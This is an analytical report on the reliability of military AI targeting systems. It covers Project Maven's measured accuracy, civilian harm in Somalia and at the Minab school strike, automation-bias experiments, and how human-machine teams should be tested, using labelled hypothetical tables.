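The Pentagon said it removed its weapons testing reports from public view because adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities. An official told Responsible Statecraft that the test office had moved the reports to a secure network for authorised staff, but did not say whether future ones would be public (*Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*). Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) quotes critics who see the removal as part of a wider effort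 to reduce scrutiny. One of them, Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, argued that Congress would have much less information for deciding how to buy new weapons. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross also objected, accusing the Pentagon in an August letter of providing no analysis to justify reorganising the test office (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

POGO also concludes that the removal appears to violate federal law. One statute requires an annual report to Congress that is unclassified and free of restrictions on distribution, and another requires the Pentagon to publish such reports.

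The security concern is reasonable in principle. An opponent who learns that a classifier fails on snow-covered vehicles seen from above knows which conditions to wait for, and software can now search decades of reports for such details in minutes. But this is a weak justification for removing old reports. Anyone could have copied them over the previous 25 years, the files were still reachable at their old addresses on 17 August, and POGO has since posted its own copies. The argument is stronger for future reports, in which the Pentagon could withhold particular weaknesses and still disclose whether a system had passed an adequate test.

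Public reports are also a limited check on AI. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst and a defender of the test office, told Responsible Statecraft that the reports had already lost much of their content and no longer showed which weapons had performed well or badly.

### What a useful reliability report would show

An average score does little to help a commander decide whether to trust a system in a particular place. A useful report would give the results and the number of trials for each condition. The figures below are invented. An "undetected" error is a wrong label that the system's checks did not flag.

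| Condition | Trials | Error rate | Highest plausible error rate | Average confidence | Undetected errors, as a share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, open ground | 400 | 2% | 4% | 97% | 1.5% |
| Summer, woodland | 200 | 8% | 12% | 93% | 4.5% |
| Snow, open ground | 100 | 12% | 19% | 92% | 5% |
| Snow, woodland | 20 | 25% | 46% | 90% | 15% |
| New vehicle type | 30 | 100% | 100% | 91% | 40% |
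| All trials | 750 | 9.5% | – | 95% | 4.7% |

The system is right in 90.5% of all trials, but more than half of the trials took place in the easiest conditions. A planner can calculate a more relevant figure by weighting each row by the share of vehicles expected in that category. If, in a winter offensive, 40% of vehicles are in snow on open ground, 35% are in snowy woodland, 10% are in each summer setting and 5% are of a new type, the expected error rate doubles to about 20%, and undetected errors double to about 10% of all vehicles. The calculation assumes that the error rates in each row will be the same on the new battlefield as on the test range.

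A report should list the worst group's result separately because an opponent can seek out those conditions. However, when a report covers many small groups, some will score badly by chance. If a system had a true error rate of 10% in all of 50 groups, and each group had 20 trials, the chance that at least one group would show an error rate of 25% or more would be 89%. Testers should repeat the worst results with new vehicles before treating them as real weaknesses. They should not dismiss these results either, since the 20 trials in snowy woodland are consistent with a true error rate close to one half.

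Calibration also varies by condition. Across all trials, confidence exceeds accuracy by about four percentage points. In snowy woodland the gap is 15 points, and for the new vehicle type the system reports 91% confidence and is always wrong. An operator who relied on the overall figure would trust the system's labels far too much in both cases.

Undetected errors do the most damage, because nothing prompts a second look. The rate combines the quality of the classifier with that of its safeguards:

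undetected error rate = wrong answers that raise no warning ÷ all inputs

Neither accuracy nor a detector's AUROC can replace it, since a detector can miss many of the classifier's errors, as Rainey and colleagues found.

Testers can count undetected errors on a test range because they know what every vehicle there is. To measure how many errors the people checking the output miss, testers can insert known wrong labels into an exercise. If staff correct 45 of 60, they miss a quarter of such errors. After deployment, a unit can have specialists examine a random sample of labels that raised no warning. Finding no errors in 300 of them would put the error rate among such labels below about 1% for that period and place.

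The rows of such a report would also be the most useful part to an opponent, so a force has good reason to show them only to the people who plan and carry out operations. It could still publish the number of trials, the share that used unfamiliar inputs, which office ran the trials, and whether the system met its requirement in the group where it performed worst.

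## What field use has shown about machine and human error

Public evidence on machine and human error in real operations is very limited. For Project Maven, it consists mainly of a few accuracy figures, one before-and-after count of casualties, and journalists' accounts of particular strikes.

### Maven's measured accuracy

The most quoted figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times' account of the data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software's error rate was therefore about two and a half times theirs (40% against 16%). In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

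The analysts worked with the XVIII Airborne Corps and were probably more practised at the task than most. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the corps's part in making Maven usable.

These accounts omit details such as the types of object, the number of images, and whether the people and the software saw the same ones. It is also unclear whether false alarms lowered the score. The overall figure also depends on the mix of conditions. If a fifth of the images showed bad conditions and Maven scored 30% on those, it must have scored 67.5% on the rest to reach 60% overall. There is no human figure for bad weather. Fog hides tanks from people as well, so the gap between analysts and software in fog could be wider or narrower than 24 points.

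Maven reportedly performed worse in new places. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven, mentions models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Snow in Ukraine and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets also caused trouble. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the book puts the first models' detection accuracy in new terrain below 30%, and at times below 10%. The radar experiments showed the same pattern, although most of the published figures on Maven trace back to one news organisation and one of its reporters.

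Newer figures mostly measure speed. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before developers added language models and 5,000 afterwards. The software has changed since 2024, so the 60% accuracy figure may no longer hold, but the newer accounts don't include an updated one.

### Civilian harm in Somalia

Accuracy on test images does not show what happens to people on the ground. The monitoring group Airwars, working with the news site The Intercept, tried to measure that in Somalia. In *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Airwars uses Manson's reporting to date Maven's arrival at a Somali airbase to December 2017, and compares the two years before with the two years after. *Bot Mutiny* gives the counts of strikes and deaths, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

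| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The higher rate therefore accounts for about 19 of the 54 additional deaths.

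Chance could explain much of the change in the last row. The fractions correspond to about 9 harmful strikes before Maven and a little over 30 after. If the underlying risk had not changed and the strikes were independent, a gap that large between the fractions would appear roughly a quarter of the time.

Policy changed in the same period. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty before a strike. Lower-level commanders could also approve strikes, and the military used more contractors. The rule change came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period includes both strict and loose rules. Strikes had also begun to increase before Maven. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019), US Africa Command counted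 35 strikes in 2017, almost all of which must have preceded Maven, and 47 in 2018.

A fair test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and The Intercept itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases. The analysis supports the narrower conclusion in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Somalia is also a poor test of unfamiliar conditions, because developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of Somali drone video.

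Palantir, which supplies the Maven Smart System, replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The article includes no Pentagon response. Africa Command disputed casualty claims in 2019, saying that the insurgent group al Shabaab pressed local people to make false claims, and in 2020 it said it was assessing allegations from Airwars. Its own counts of civilian deaths may be too low. Experts told The Intercept in 2020 that looser targeting standards could lead the military to count dead civilians as combatants.

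A case from Syria shows how a correct detection can still lead to civilian harm. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, people wrongly judged the vehicle to be a threat. The software had correctly found a vehicle, so a test of the detector would count the case as a success.

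### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182. Most of the dead were children.

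US responsibility is well supported. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the military's own preliminary inquiry had found the US responsible, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November, so most of what follows rests on satellite images and statements from anonymous officials.

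The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) found that the building lay inside the military perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. A satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings.

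An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, says the tool had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times but never updated the entry.

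The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the military used seven-year-old imagery. An image from about 2019 would have shown the playground. If both reports are right, the image's age cannot fully explain the error, and somebody either misread the image or did not look closely.

Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites sources who told CNN that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about badly outdated intelligence on potential targets, including the school, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts appeared in the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

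The military has been slow to learn from the case. Analysts completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week, but as of early July nobody had ordered the third, a full review of the intelligence. A US official told CNN that the separate inquiry was meant to replace that stage. The investigators submitted their findings in April. The official said the later delay was due to failures that went back years and needed more examination.

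### What is known about AI's part

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials have said the Pentagon used Maven to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons. Maven's role in selecting this building is less certain.

Early accounts of the deadly school strike in Iran blamed people. According to Gizmodo, officials told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who said the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, which analysts choose in advance and keep on a list built up over decades. A July letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) also describes preselected lists.

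Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site. Both accounts could be true if Maven took an old, human-made entry from the database and put it on a new list of proposed targets, though no public document confirms that this happened.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarises Bloomberg's investigation, but its headline overstates the findings. Officials involved in the inquiry named over-reliance on AI as one contributing factor, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

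Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. These functions show that such a check is possible, but not that the earlier version malfunctioned, because nobody has shown that it was supposed to check the intelligence.

Claims about Claude, the Anthropic language model that Maven incorporates, are even weaker. The Decoder repeats reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive part. Neither source connects Claude with the school's entry.

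The claim that AI would have prevented the strike is also conjecture. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because an internet search could have found the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. But a search helps only if the system includes it and someone acts on the result.

### Why a check for unfamiliar inputs would have missed the school

If the cause was an outdated entry, the detectors described earlier could not have caught it, because the input was not unusual. An entry for a naval facility, with coordinates and an old image, resembles thousands of others. The record had not been updated when the site changed, so it looked as familiar in 2026 as it had when it was correct.

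A new photograph might not have set off such a detector either, because schools are common buildings and a model trained on satellite images would probably have rated this one as ordinary. The useful information was the conflict between the new image and the old label, which a detector can't measure if it receives only one of them.

Other kinds of check suit this error better:

- A date check compares the age of a record with a limit.
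- Change detection compares a current image with the one behind the original label.
- A cross-check looks for the same coordinates in an independent source, such as public maps or business listings.

The simplest check is to flag old records by date, and CNN's sources describe warnings of that kind. But if many records are old, a date warning does little to single out the dangerous ones. Suppose 400 of 1,000 targets carry such a warning and an analyst needs 30 minutes to verify each. Verifying them all would take 200 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 25 analysts. That is manageable a few days before a campaign but impossible in the last hour before it starts. Change detection and cross-checks could shorten the queue by showing which old records conflict with newer evidence.

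### How human review works and where it weakens

Albergotti's sources describe several layers of review. Analysts build the target list, military lawyers scrutinise it, and reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. They can request a computer comparison of satellite images if they notice an anomaly. The commander then decides. An optional step, target vetting, checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it for Minab.

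Layers of review work well when each reviewer can notice what the others missed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian sites, and each of three reviewers independently catches 80% of such errors. The chance that all three miss a given error is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so on average 0.16 of the 20 errors get through.

Now suppose that for five of those sites, all the reviewers see the same faulty record, with nothing in it to suggest a mistake. About five errors get through, and a fourth reviewer makes almost no difference. Catching these errors requires new evidence, such as a current image. This is probably why several reviews of the building in Minab did not help.

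Speed also weakens review by leaving less time to check each target. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had split the checking that day, each team would have had about 29 minutes per target. At 5,000 targets a day, it would have less than six. Analysts had prepared many of the first day's targets well in advance, so these figures illustrate the pressure on a final check and do not measure the time anyone spent on the school.

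Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence and that mistakes will follow. Jack Shanahan, who once oversaw Project Maven, has warned of "short-circuiting critical human review". But he told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that the targeting profession had declined long before this war. By 2017, he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs.

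### Experiments on automation bias

The staff who expected Maven to flag bad intelligence may have checked less themselves. If they missed a problem because Maven did not flag it, they made what psychologists call an error of omission. Following a machine's wrong advice is an error of commission.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested students on a simulated flight task. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it in 65% of cases, even though the instruments contradicted it.

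*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), reports experiments on a task closer to targeting. Volunteers controlling a simulated armed drone saw a rapid series of images marked as enemy or ally. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, and had to identify it and decide whether to fire. After they identified it, a robot gave a random opinion. When the robot disagreed, volunteers reversed their identification in 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in another, and their accuracy fell.

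The volunteers had some reason to defer, because they did not know that the advice was random and could not look at the marked image again. An approver who sees only a map symbol is in a similar position. But the students in the flight task often ignored the reliable instruments in front of them. Better evidence therefore helps only if the reviewer has time and a reason to look at it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. This suggests that a brief introduction to a system could make operators trust it too much, although the study did not test a training course.

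None of these experiments used serving target analysts, who might be more careful because of their training and sense of responsibility, or less careful because of fatigue and the pace of a real campaign. The experiments show that over-reliance is common, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate for a military headquarters.

### Comparing machines, people and teams

Some current and former officials argue that machines already outperform tired operators. People have made terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988, the overwhelmed crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with US strikes that killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in Afghanistan in 2021. Albergotti draws a comparison with self-driving cars, which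 cause some horrific accidents but, he says, far fewer fatal ones than human drivers.

Software doesn't tire, and it can compare every target with current images, which no staff could do by hand. But on the 2024 figures, Maven would do better than analysts only if fatigue reduced their accuracy from 84% to below 60%, and the published data include no test of tired analysts. The best tool in the Air Force's planning experiments beat staff working under time pressure, but on a different task and with carefully prepared data.

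Critics of faster targeting have a good reply to the comparison with cars. Safer driving reduces deaths if the number of journeys stays about the same, but faster targeting increases the number of strikes. If software halved the rate of mistaken strikes and commanders carried out three times as many strikes, mistaken strikes would rise by half. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that unchallenged false assumptions often cause civilian casualties, and that AI can speed up these errors if it merely copies existing tasks. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

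In August 2026, Pfaff proposed judging the human-machine team instead of the model alone. In Maven's figures, the analyst is right about 84% of objects and the model about 60%. If their errors are independent and the analyst forms an opinion before seeing the model's label, then of 1,000 objects, both are right about 504, only the analyst about 336, only the model about 96, and neither about 64. The team's accuracy can therefore differ from the model's, depending on how often the analyst switches to the model's answer when only the analyst is right and when only the model is right.

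| Model alone | Analyst alone | Switches when only the model is right | Switches when only the analyst is right | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84% | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| 60% | 84% | 30% | 30% | 77% |
| 60% | 84% | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| 80% | 84% | 70% | 70% | 81% |

With the weaker model, the team does worse than the analyst would alone unless the analyst is at least 3.5 times as likely to switch when the model is right as when it is wrong (336 ÷ 96). The model in the last row is much better than the one in the third row and would rank higher if the models were tested alone, but the team using it does worse because the analyst trusts it indiscriminately.

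Team tests need qualified people and realistic workloads, and their results may not apply to a less experienced unit. A single team score also may not show whether the software, the operator or the data caused an error, which developers need to know to fix it.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). An exercise with an accurate database would not show how well those changes handle another outdated entry like the one for Minab. Testers would have to plant outdated records among accurate ones, run the exercise at wartime speed, and count how many of the planted targets reach a commander and how many the commander approves.
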